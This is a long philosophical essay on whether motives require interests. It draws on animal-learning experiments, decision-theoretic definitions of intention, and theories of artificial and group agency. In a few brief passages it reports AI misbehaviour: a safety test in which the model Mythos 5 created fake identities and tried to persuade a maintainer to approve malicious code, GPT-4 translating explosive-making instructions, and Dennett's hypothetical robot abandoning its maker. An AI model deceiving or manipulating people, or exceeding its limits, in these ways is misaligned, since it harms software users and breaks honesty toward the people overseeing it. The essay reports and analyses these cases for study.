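The best-known failure of the first criterion comes from Hershberger's (1986) experiment in *An approach through the looking-glass*. He put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time into a straight runway with a food cup they had learned to eat from. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as it. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the other 20 it moved half as far. In each group, only the cup moved for half the chicks, while for the rest everything they could see moved with it.

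Suppose the cup is 20 centimetres in front of a chick and moves in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. If the chick walks 5 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moves 10 centimetres further away, so the gap grows to 25. If the chick walks 20 centimetres away instead, the cup follows it for 40 centimetres and the chick can eat. If the cup moves only half as far as the chick, the chick can catch it by walking 40 centimetres forward. The first solution takes less walking, but it requires the chick to walk away from the food.

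Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. The table gives the percentage of trials on which they succeeded.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything the chick could see | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched off the motor at the end, all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks that had failed could walk to food. They were not sluggish either, since some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell.

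Hershberger explains the result by proposing that a chick picks something to approach and its legs then work automatically to make the image of that thing grow. In the reversed runway, each step makes the image shrink, which prompts more steps. The feedback is therefore positive, as in a thermostat wired backwards. On this account, the chick can select a target but can't adapt its movements to reach it.

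Chick No. 3, one of those whose whole surroundings moved, did much better than the others, succeeding on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head held high and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape above the cup came into view, then lowered its head and ate. Hershberger takes this to be a fixed routine in which the sight of the tape was the signal to stop, because whenever the chick lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. Perhaps it had learned that sidestepping brought food. To find out, he would have had to make sidestepping fail and see whether the chick gave it up.

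Heyes and Dickinson argue that the chicks' approach fails the first criterion, since the chicks kept approaching the food even though this drove it away. Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff object that the chicks in the reversed runway still got food about 30% of the time, which may have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answer with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal. The pecking died out because the signal no longer came before food. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

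The reply works well for the pigeon. If the bird had been acting on knowledge of what pecking did, it would have kept still once keeping still had worked. Instead, the success of keeping still started it pecking again. The evidence from the chicks is less direct. Those for which only the cup moved got better at first and then worse, but Hershberger attributes this to a conflict between two targets. They learned to walk to the tape that marked the right spot and turn round to eat, but later began to turn too early, which sent the cup away.

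The chicks seem to have had a motive. They were hungry and growing, so food was in their interest on every account of interests, and a chick that lunges at a food cup with its wings flapping seems to want what is in it. But it can't use different means when the usual ones fail. Okasha, following other critics, thinks the first criterion is too strict, because an animal might act from states like beliefs and desires without being able to learn that a reward now depends on a different act. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, allows for this by arguing that an animal's reasons for action can be tied to a particular context. On this view, a chick might have a reason to approach food without being able to see it as a reason to retreat.

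### Making a reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson tested the second criterion with rats in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived now and then regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever, let each rat eat one of the two kinds, and injected it with lithium chloride, which made it ill. Some rats ate the food they had worked for, and others ate the free food. After several pairings, the rats came to avoid the food that had preceded the illness. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever but provided no pellets of either kind.

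The rats that had learned to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than the rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Illness in general can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Nothing bad had ever followed a lever press, and since no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing produced something nasty. The natural explanation is that they combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

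In 1982 Adams reported that this result depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not made them ill. Psychologists call pressing after the longer training a habit, because it no longer depends on how the animal now values the food.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained for just as long on two levers that produced different foods still responded to devaluation. The effect has been hard to reproduce in people, and in 2018 de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which longer training failed to make behaviour habitual. But where the change does occur, it shows that an animal can keep its interests while the outcome loses control over its behaviour. A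 rat that has earned 500 pellets can fare well or badly just as much as one that has earned 100, and it dislikes the spoiled food just as much. The only difference is how much this dislike affects its lever pressing.

### Learning what a food is worth

Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for a new kind of food, then tested them when they were full, without giving any food during the test. Rats that had never eaten this food when full still pressed about as much as hungry rats, but those that had eaten it when full pressed less. From such results, Dickinson and Balleine argued in 1994 that an animal may need to experience an outcome in a new bodily state before the outcome's value for action changes.

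Heyes and Dickinson report a similar finding from experiments by Dickinson and Dawson. Rats learned to work for sugar water and food pellets while hungry. When they later became thirsty, the sugar water should have been worth more to them, but their behaviour changed accordingly only if they had already consumed both while thirsty. An experimenter who left out this step would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the rats' behaviour had nothing to do with desire.

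These findings are a problem for the view that bodily needs turn causes into motives. The rat's need for water changes as soon as it becomes thirsty, but the value that governs its pressing doesn't change until it has drunk the sugar water while thirsty. So for this kind of action, the rat is moved by what it has learned about the outcome, and its need affects the action through that learning.

Felt experience may matter more here than bodily need. Sometimes a rat that has been ill after eating a food has to taste it again before it works less for it. In 1995 Balleine, Garner and Dickinson gave rats an anti-sickness drug before this second tasting, and devaluation then reduced their pressing less. Dickinson and Balleine came to think that an animal learns what an outcome is worth from how it feels. If they are right, felt concern helps produce the values on which rats act, which is the strongest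 experimental support in this research for the interest requirement. But the drug acts on receptors in the gut and brain, so it may weaken a signal of sickness whether or not the rat feels anything. Even if rats need the feeling to acquire values, something else might acquire them differently.

### Two controllers before and after devaluation

A hypothetical example with numbers makes the logic of the devaluation test easier to see. Two simple devices control a rat-like robot that can press a lever or pull a chain. Pressing the lever brings a pellet 80% of the time, and pulling the chain brings sugar water 50% of the time. A pellet is worth 10 and a drink of sugar water 8.

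The first device stores only a strength for each response, which it has learned by averaging the rewards that followed. After long training the strengths are 8 for the lever and 4 for the chain. The second device stores how likely each outcome is and what it is currently worth, and works out the value of an act when it needs it:

value of an act = probability of the outcome × current value of the outcome

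Now the pellets become nasty and their value drops from 10 to −5, while both devices are disconnected from the lever and the chain.

| | Lever | Chain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strengths, before | 8 | 4 | Presses the lever |
| Stored strengths, after | 8 | 4 | Presses the lever |
| Probability × value, before | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Presses the lever |
| Probability × value, after | 0.8 × (−5) = −4 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Pulls the chain |

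Before devaluation, nobody can tell the devices apart by watching the robot. Afterwards, the second device changes the robot's behavior at once, while the first keeps producing the same behavior because its stored strengths haven't changed.

The example also shows why Adams and Dickinson gave no food in the test. Suppose the first device moves a strength a tenth of the way towards each new result. If pellets still came, each press would bring −4 on average, and the strength of pressing would fall from 8 to 6.8, 5.7, 4.7 and then 3.9. The robot would switch to the chain after four presses, as if it had known from the start that pellets had become bad. With no food, each press brings 0 and the switch takes seven presses. Pressing therefore declines even in a device that doesn't represent outcomes, which is why the experimenters needed a second group of rats for comparison.

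In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that brains contain controllers of both kinds and rely on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Early in training, an animal has had too few rewards to build reliable response strengths. After much practice these are reliable, and working out values each time may no longer be worth the effort. This would explain why practice can lead to habits.

### A program with values that somebody typed in

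A programmer can write the second device in a few minutes, since it needs only four numbers and some multiplication. When she replaces the 10 with −5, the program immediately stops pressing the lever. If it also updates its probabilities from experience, then unlike the chicks, it will give up an act that has stopped working. It then meets both criteria, although its values are numbers she typed in and nothing in the program seems to fare well or badly.

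Such a program has "functional agency" as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines it. It generates actions towards some objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. The paper excludes the thermostat, because it has no such representation and can't adapt. Functional agency is autonomy about means, which the paper distinguishes from the stronger autonomy of a system that generates its own goals. The program chooses between the lever and the chain using the value that the programmer assigned to pellets.

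This difference is real, but it doesn't correspond exactly to having interests. A rat never decided to like sugar either. Its values change when it tastes something or feels sick, perhaps because tastes and sickness matter to it, but the devaluation test doesn't show where those values came from. Injecting the rat with lithium chloride reduces the food's value in guiding its actions and also makes the food unpleasant, so the experiment can't show whether the first change requires the second. In the program, only the first change occurs.

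The test therefore detects whether the value of an outcome controls behavior. Two people can agree about every result in the table above and still disagree about whether the program has a desire. Someone who accepts the interest requirement will say that the program has a number where the rat has a desire, while someone who rejects it will say that the program has a simple desire but no interests. The program refutes the requirement if control by outcome value is enough for a motive, but that is what they disagree about.

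### Intention as a difference that a guarantee would make

Devaluation is a way to test what an agent would do if the outcome were worth less. Another approach is to test what it would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this second test. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants, but wouldn't bother if they were guaranteed to grow without water. By this definition, she intends to make them grow by watering them.

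In its simplest form, an agent who does *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* if there is some alternative act *a*′ such that

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed),

where *U* is the agent's utility, a number for how well things turn out by the agent's standard. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. The arrows below run from causes to effects.

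```
Fire  ──→  Insurance money  ──→  Bob's utility
  │
  └────→  Alice's car destroyed
```

If the insurance pays £50,000 and nothing else matters to Bob, setting fire to the garage has a utility of 50,000 and leaving it alone has a utility of 0. If he were guaranteed the money either way, leaving the garage alone would also be worth 50,000, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed instead, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The result depends on how the agent understands the situation. If a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he did not intend to kill him that way.

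People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and giving up the money costs her 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but if she were guaranteed any two, it would be worth 8. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Each of her three reasons belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't want it and it belongs to no such set, so she doesn't intend to get it.

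The definition works well for the woman at the window, because it gives us a way to find out whether she opened it out of a desire to help the stranger or a desire to get rid of the smell of paint. Suppose she did it for the stranger. She would then have stayed in her chair if guaranteed that he would cool down anyway, but not if guaranteed that the smell would go. If she did it because of the smell, the reverse is true.

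Because nobody can inspect an agent's picture of the world directly, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the behaviour changes. They apply it to a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

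Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best by its own standard, whatever the observer changes, and changes its behaviour only to do better. Real agents don't always meet these conditions. In 1969 Allen Neuringer reported that pigeons and rats go on working for food when the same food is freely available beside them. By the behavioural version, food wasn't a sufficient reason for their work. They may have liked working or acted from habit, and the change in circumstances doesn't show which. The intervention can also change more than intended. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have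 changed how the model interpreted the text, or how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

"Utility" in this definition means whatever the agent's choices maximise, which can depend on a stranger's comfort or on a number that a programmer typed in. The definition therefore doesn't assume that the agent has interests, though the word may suggest it. One of the theorems does resemble the specific version of the interest requirement, because under it an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the act through the outcome to the agent's utility. But if we call whatever the agent's choices maximise an interest, the specific version is trivially true.

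### Equal behaviour in two simulated creatures

Each of these tests relies on how a system behaves or would behave in other circumstances. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) argues that no amount of such evidence can establish that a goal means anything to the system pursuing it. Her "animats" are simulated creatures that move left or right while blocks fall towards them. To leave descendants, they have to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Each can have up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, and the connections evolve.

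Of 50 populations that evolved for 60,000 generations, 13 produced animats that never made a mistake. An observer could say that any of them was trying to catch the small blocks. But in some, signals ran only from the sensors to the motors, while in 6 of the 13, elements also fed back to one another.

Albantakis thinks this matters because of integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. The measure, Φ, is roughly the information the system would lose if cut in two at its weakest point. When signals run only one way, Φ is zero. Albantakis concludes that such a system is only a cascade of switches that an observer groups together for convenience, with no single entity for which a goal could mean anything. The two central elements of an animat with feedback do form such an entity, though a tiny one.

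Her negative claim is convincing and doesn't depend on integrated information theory. The experimenter chose the rule about blocks, and an animat's success at following it doesn't make the rule its own. Finding information about the blocks in the animat's circuits wouldn't show this either, because an observer can often read information from a state that the system itself doesn't use. Her positive claim is much more disputable. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, and it surprisingly implies that a large enough one-way network could behave exactly like a creature with goals, pass every devaluation test, and have no goals of its own.

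Even if the theory is correct, integration is not an interest. It might show that there is one thing rather than several, and so settle what would have a stake if anything did. But two elements that constrain each other are not obviously better off when a small block lands on them. Albantakis herself says that the animats are a long way from agents with intrinsic goals, and that it remains to be determined what kind of structure such goals require.

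### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Perhaps there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until someone has decided how to look at it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for this by taking four conditions of agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and trying to show that each depends on a choice:

- *A boundary.* When a person feels her way with a stick, one can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
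- *Being the source of its own actions.* Whether a causal model identifies something as the source depends on which variables the modeller included.
- *Having a goal.* We can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a thermostat stuck at 20°C as having the goal of staying there. Any behaviour at all is the best possible for a system to which every outcome is worth zero.
- *Adapting.* A device that follows one fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. Someone who counts any change of output will call it adaptive, and someone who requires a change in the rule will not.

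The result of Ward and colleagues' behavioural test depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. If a room is guaranteed to be warm, a thermostat leaves the heating off. If that counts as a change in its behaviour, the thermostat seems to have intended to warm the room, but if only a change in its rule counts, it had no such intention.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Their examples do show that we have to settle some questions before asking whether something is an agent. They also claim that the answers to those questions are arbitrary, which is less clear. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference too, but once we decide to measure it relative to the road, there is only one right answer. Similarly, we can describe either robot controller as aiming at pellets before the pellets are devalued, but devaluing them changes the behaviour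 of only one controller. An experimenter who can intervene can therefore narrow down a system's possible goals much more than one who can only observe it.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, similarly object to theories that identify agents from outside, because predicting that a system will behave *as if* it had a goal does not explain what causes the behavior. They propose that an agent's higher-level states follow their own laws and influence its physical parts. They want to explain how an act begins within the agent, and their explanation would apply whether or not the agent had anything at stake.

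Abel and colleagues' argument doesn't mention interests either, but it raises a problem for the view that acting for a reason requires them. If we draw the boundary around the program that chooses between the lever and the chain, there are no obvious interests inside it, but if we also include the programmer who sets the program's values, her many interests are inside. So the interest requirement could count the same lever-pressing as motivated under one boundary but not the other.

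One possible response is that interests determine an agent's boundary. A woman with toothache doesn't need an observer to decide whose toothache it is, and the programmer's toothache doesn't belong to the larger system that includes her program. This is plausible if interests require felt experience, but harder to defend if they require only a good of one's own, because a bee and its colony can both do well or badly, and what is good for the colony may kill the bee. Abel and colleagues could also object that drawing the boundary around whatever has the interests is one more principle for choosing a frame. It may be the right principle, but a person who adopts it has already decided that interests matter to agency, so she can't use the result as evidence that they do.

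## Possible agents without interests

A single thing that acted for reasons and had no interests would refute the interest requirement. A defender of the requirement can reject any proposed example, such as a clever machine, by denying that it acts for reasons or by finding some interest in it. Her opponents therefore also need a theory of what it takes to have beliefs and desires that applies to the example and doesn't require having a stake in anything. Dennett offers the best-known theory of this kind.

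### Desires as a means of prediction

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains Dennett's view that there are three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics to predict where a sliding rock will stop. We take the design stance when we assume that a laptop works as its makers intended, and so predict that it will open a file when its owner clicks on it. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

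According to Dennett, to really have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that this strategy reliably predicts. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its electronics, but she can predict that it will take her undefended queen by reasoning that it wants to win and can see that nothing protects the queen. She doesn't need to ask whether losing would be bad for the program.

The theory would be empty if it implied that everything has desires. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. Describing it as wanting to stay where it is adds nothing, because everyone could already predict that it would stay put. Such a description adds a little in the case of a thermostat, and Dennett accepts that a thermostat has a few beliefs of a very undemanding kind. They are barely about temperature, since the same device would keep a water tank full if connected to a float and a valve. As a device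 gains more senses and more ways of acting, it becomes harder to give it a different job without changing how it works inside. Dennett finds no point along the way at which real beliefs begin.

One objection is that this makes desires depend on who is watching. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, but it doesn't follow that people have none. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. They could predict every movement of the woman's arm as she opens the window for the stranger without noticing that she would have tried the door if the window had been stuck.

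Dennett's advice for working out what people want is to start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then add whatever they believe is good for them. A defender of the interest requirement could object that this looks like a list of interests, so the intentional stance may assume them. But the advice works well only for guessing the desires of living things. For the chess program, we start from the rules of chess or the program's earlier games, and our predictions are just as good.

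She can still deny that being predictable in this way is enough for wanting something. If she agrees with Helm that nothing has desires unless things matter to it, she will say that the chess program fits the pattern without having the desire. Dennett's theory doesn't refute her, but she has to explain what wanting requires beyond the pattern and why we should believe animals have it.

### Companies that make up their minds

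People often say that a company wants to enter a market or believes that a rival is weak. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such statements can be literally true. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) reports List's definition of an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Neither kind of state has to be in a single brain.

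A company's beliefs are not always just a summary of what its directors believe. In the following example, three directors agree that they should build a factory only if enough people will buy the product and the company can afford the building.

| | Will enough people buy it? | Can we afford it? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
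| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself. One solution is to vote on only the first two questions and use the answers to settle the third. The company then builds the factory because people will buy the product and it can afford the building, although two of the three directors oppose building it. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that any procedure, not just majority voting, will sometimes give inconsistent answers if it treats all members equally, treats all questions alike and accepts every consistent set of opinions. To be consistent, a company must therefore sometimes hold views that don't match its members' views on each question.

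The philosopher Peter French had earlier argued that a company's organisation chart and rules turn the acts of individuals into decisions of the company. Manuel Velasquez objected that a company's actions always originate in its members. According to Fourie, Velasquez later argued that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so a company has them only in an "as-if" sense. The voting example is a good reply to the claim that companies merely add up their members' opinions, but not to the claim that intentions require consciousness, which is close to what a defender of the interest requirement already believes.

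On Feinberg's account and on sentience accounts, a company has no interests beyond those of its members. On an account based on self-maintenance, it is less clear whether a company has interests of its own, because it replaces the staff and equipment it depends on. But suppose a company's shareholders sell its assets for more than it could ever have earned, the staff all find better jobs, and the customers switch to a product they prefer. Everyone connected with the company is better off, and it is hard to feel sorry for the company itself, even though it no longer exists. List and Pettit themselves hold that things are good only if they are good for individual sentient beings. If they are right about this too, a company is an agent with no good that matters for its own sake.

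A company is still not a clean counterexample, because its members have interests. The second director voted against the factory but may work hard to get it built, because he cares about his job and about sticking to what the board has agreed. A defender could say that a company's interests come from its members. She wouldn't have to say that a thermostat's interests come from the householder, since a householder isn't part of a thermostat in the way that directors are part of a company.

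Suppose the company gradually replaces its directors and staff with programs that apply the same rules to the same evidence. It makes the same decisions about building factories, but eventually nobody inside it cares about anything. Either the company stopped being an agent without any of its decisions changing, or its agency never depended on its members' interests. People who already think programs can't have motives will choose the first answer, so the argument about companies becomes one about programs.

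### Degrees and types of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency along five dimensions. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single line between agents and everything else.

| Dimension | What it involves | Something that has at least a little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them despite disturbances | A bacterium or a chess program |
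| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and, at higher levels, relying on what it has learned | A cat |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | A robot that moves things |
| Planning | Having learned that one outcome can be useful for reaching another | A scrub jay |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | A human being |

A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has little efficacy but scores highly on every other dimension of agency. A program that plays a video game can start its own moves, but it affects only a virtual world. On Dung's account, one thing is more of an agent than another overall only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some. Many pairs therefore can't be ranked overall.

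Dung gave unaided chatbots low scores for autonomy and efficacy because they produce text only when prompted, and a person must then act on it. Developers have since given language models many ways to act on their own. Fourie cites a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute on a test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, in which the model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. This behavior is hard to describe without the intentional stance.

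The five dimensions don't include consciousness or having a stake in anything. Dung left consciousness out on purpose because it is very hard to study, and defining agency in terms of it would make agency equally hard to study. This is a good reason for scientists to keep the two ideas separate, but it isn't evidence that a full agent could exist without experience. Dung accepts that this remains an open question.

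Interests do enter his account later. He says that having goals is necessary for any interests based on agency, and that a being capable of reflection may come to care about its interests by reflecting on and endorsing them. This reverses the order that the explanatory version of the interest requirement needs. If caring comes from reflecting on goals an agent already has, every sophisticated agent might have interests, but those interests wouldn't be what made its goals into motives.

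Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs flexibly with different goals, and can also reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without reflection. Wilcox gives two arguments that it could. First, a professional tennis player has no time to deliberate during a match and may be unable to reconstruct her reasons afterwards, but we still praise or criticise her for the shots she chose. Second, reflection doesn't obviously give anyone a special kind of control. If a creature without it simply follows its strongest desire, then perhaps a person who reflects simply follows her strongest preference about which desires to have. If Wilcox is right, acting for reasons takes less than Dung's conditions suggest, which makes it easier for animals and, unless something else excludes them, for machines.

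Whereas Dung asks which capacities a system has and to what degree, Fourie's typology classifies agents along three dimensions. An agent may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations.

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and moral | Conventional, as with any adult | Controversial, as with an AI system |
| Individual and legal | Conventional, as with an adult who signs a contract | Controversial, as with an animal or an AI system |
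| Collective and moral | Contested, as with a nation blamed for its past | Contested, as with a company blamed for a disaster |
| Collective and legal | Contested, as with a nation that owes reparations | Conventional, as with a company that sues |

Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions, whether or not they are intentional. A court can hold a company to a contract without deciding whether the company wanted anything. So even if companies have no interests, their legal agency doesn't show that agents don't need them. The interest requirement doesn't apply to the legal sense of "agent", just as it doesn't apply when a chemist calls an acid an agent. Moral agency is more relevant, because Fourie ties it to intention and inner motivation. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system has it, though the reason he gives is that the standard is especially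 high.

### Acting in the light of a consideration

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, grants that a robot's program and surroundings explain what it does. He asks whether a robot can also act for motivating reasons, that is, on considerations that it *takes* to favour what it is doing. A man who sees a doctor because he keeps oversleeping acts on a consideration of this kind.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, gives the most direct argument that some programs can act for reasons. He thinks ordinary reinforcement learning provides minimal agency, but argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. One such program, R-Max, keeps a table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation brings. It chooses an action by adding up the expected rewards over a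 fixed number of steps.

Suppose such a program controls a robot at a junction. The room on the left is worth 2 points and leads nowhere. The corridor on the right is worth nothing but leads to a room worth 10. The program looks two steps ahead, so it compares 2 + 0 with 0 + 10 and goes right. If it looked only one step ahead, it would compare 2 with 0 and go left. If it then finds that the far room is locked and corrects its table, it will go left next time. Given the robot's goal, the fact that the corridor leads to the far room counts in favour of taking the corridor. The program represents this fact and acts on it.

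*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a similar ability the essential property of every agent. The article defines an agent as something that can model the outcomes of its possible actions, and the definition is meant to cover artificial as well as natural systems.

Dung objects that what Butlin calls acting for reasons is only an advanced form of goal-directedness. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain also calculates the likely results of different movements, but she knows nothing about these calculations and they aren't her reasons. This is a fair warning, since a calculation inside a system needn't belong to the system as a whole. But the robot's choice of route seems to belong to the robot as much as a rat's choice belongs to the rat.

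Sandis's word "takes" can mean two things. If taking a fact to favour an action means thinking of it *as a reason*, the robot doesn't do so, but neither does O'Brien's cat when it retreats from the dog. If it means only that the fact guides the choice in the right way, the cat does so, and the robot seems to as well. This suggests the strongest argument against the interest requirement:

1. The cat has a motive for retreating, although it can't think of anything as a reason.
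2. It has this motive because it represents the dog as something to avoid and retreating as a way to avoid it, and would behave differently if either representation changed.
3. A system with no interests could have states that play the same roles.
4. So a system with no interests could have a motive.

The first premise is hard to deny without also denying motives to most animals. A defender could reject the second by saying that the cat's fear is also part of its motive. This is reasonable, but her opponents can ask whether the fear contributes anything beyond the representations and changes in behaviour they have already described. If it does, she needs to say what it contributes to the motive, not just to the cat's experience.

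Wilcox would reject the third premise. A woman who opens the fridge only to get food must also want the food. She may want the food for some further purpose, but she must ultimately want something for its own sake, or nothing would move her at all. So every agent has at least one such "final" desire. On the attitudinal theories of pleasure that Wilcox favours, satisfying a final desire feels pleasant, and anything that can feel pleasure is sentient. He applies this argument even to an imaginary mind with no body or senses that wants only to solve arithmetic problems.

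The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half doesn't work for every final desire, even in people. A dying man may want his grandchildren to be happy long after his death, for their own sake, and feel nothing when they are. The attitudinal theories explain why some of a feeling creature's experiences are pleasant, but they don't show that anything that pursues a goal for its own sake must be able to feel. The robot pursues points for no further purpose, so either its goal isn't a desire or the argument implies that the robot enjoys scoring, which few people would believe on this evidence.

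Butlin treats agency and feeling as separate issues. In his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he asks what a system would need, besides consciousness, for its experiences to feel good or bad. He initially suggests that such experiences represent things as good or bad, or as things to obtain or avoid. A score might contribute to such a representation, but it wouldn't make the system conscious. Someone can therefore accept his argument about agency without deciding whether the robot feels anything.

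### Goals that came from somebody else

The most common reply to examples like these is that the goal isn't the robot's own. A programmer decided that the far room was worth 10 points, just as a householder decided that the living room should be at 20°C. On this view the robot has only a derived goal, and its apparent motive is the programmer's.

One of Dennett's examples seems to support this reply. The owner of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters ships it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size, weight and metal. In Panama, accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What its internal states mean depends on what people use it for. Philosophers such as Dretske and John Searle infer that such machines have only borrowed meaning, while people have original meaning. Dennett agrees about the drinks machine but denies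 that people are different.

Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen until 2401. His capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years, so he builds a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, recognise dangers and perhaps form alliances with other robots. Because the sleeper can't give it orders, it must make its own plans. It may take up projects he would have hated, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon him.

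The robot's goals derive from the sleeper, who built it to serve his own interests, but Dennett argues that this doesn't prevent it from having its own purposes. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. If being made for something else's sake did prevent a robot from having its own purposes, it would prevent us too, and we obviously do have them.

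A defender can answer that genes don't want anything. The sleeper had goals to pass on to the robot, but natural selection, which produced human purposes, has no foresight or goals. Human purposes therefore can't be derived from someone else's. This difference is real, and Dennett acknowledges it. But it helps the defender only if a goal fails to be one's own because it comes from someone with purposes.

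Human upbringing suggests that a goal can be an agent's own even if someone else instilled it. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they need someone to run their farm, and they bring her up to love farming. When she gets up at five to milk the cows, her motive is still her own. She differs from the thermostat in how she works now, because she can notice that farming is making her miserable, weigh it against other things she wants, and leave even if her parents beg her to stay. The thermostat can't do anything about its setting. The sleeper's robot is somewhere between them, because it can adopt new plans and give up old ones.

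The strongest reason to think that origin matters is that it seems to decide what counts as a mistake. Nobody can tell by looking inside the drinks machine whether it is supposed to accept quarters. Butlin also bases standards of success on history, and concludes that a system remains an agent after engineers stop its learning, because its past learning still explains what it does.

Whether something has a motive seems to depend much more on its present organisation than on its history. History may well be needed to say what a part or a device is *for*, but a heart has a function without having a motive, and the farmer's motive doesn't seem to depend on why her parents had her. Dung argues that a theory of agency shouldn't exclude anything in advance because of its origin, although he allows that research might show that origin matters. The fact that robots are built and living things are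 not therefore doesn't settle which of them have motives.

This removes one defence of the interest requirement but leaves a better one. The farmer's present organisation includes her misery, and that misery makes her reconsider. Defenders should therefore focus on whether anything now matters to the robot, regardless of who gave it its goals.

### What people see in moving shapes

People easily see motives, even in moving shapes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 undergraduates a short film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student kept almost entirely to geometry, and nearly all the others described the shapes as people. They wrote about fights and escapes, usually with the large triangle as the bully. Another 44 students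 watched the film backwards, and they too mostly told stories about people, although their stories varied more.

The viewers attributed interests to the shapes as well as goals. They saw a small triangle fleeing from a bully as having something to lose. This tendency may be why motives and interests seem to go together, but it can't show that they do, because the shapes had neither.

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people separate two aspects of having a mind. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, two at a time, for one of 18 mental capacities. They might say, for example, whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. The other characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers extracted two dimensions:

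- *Experience* covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings.
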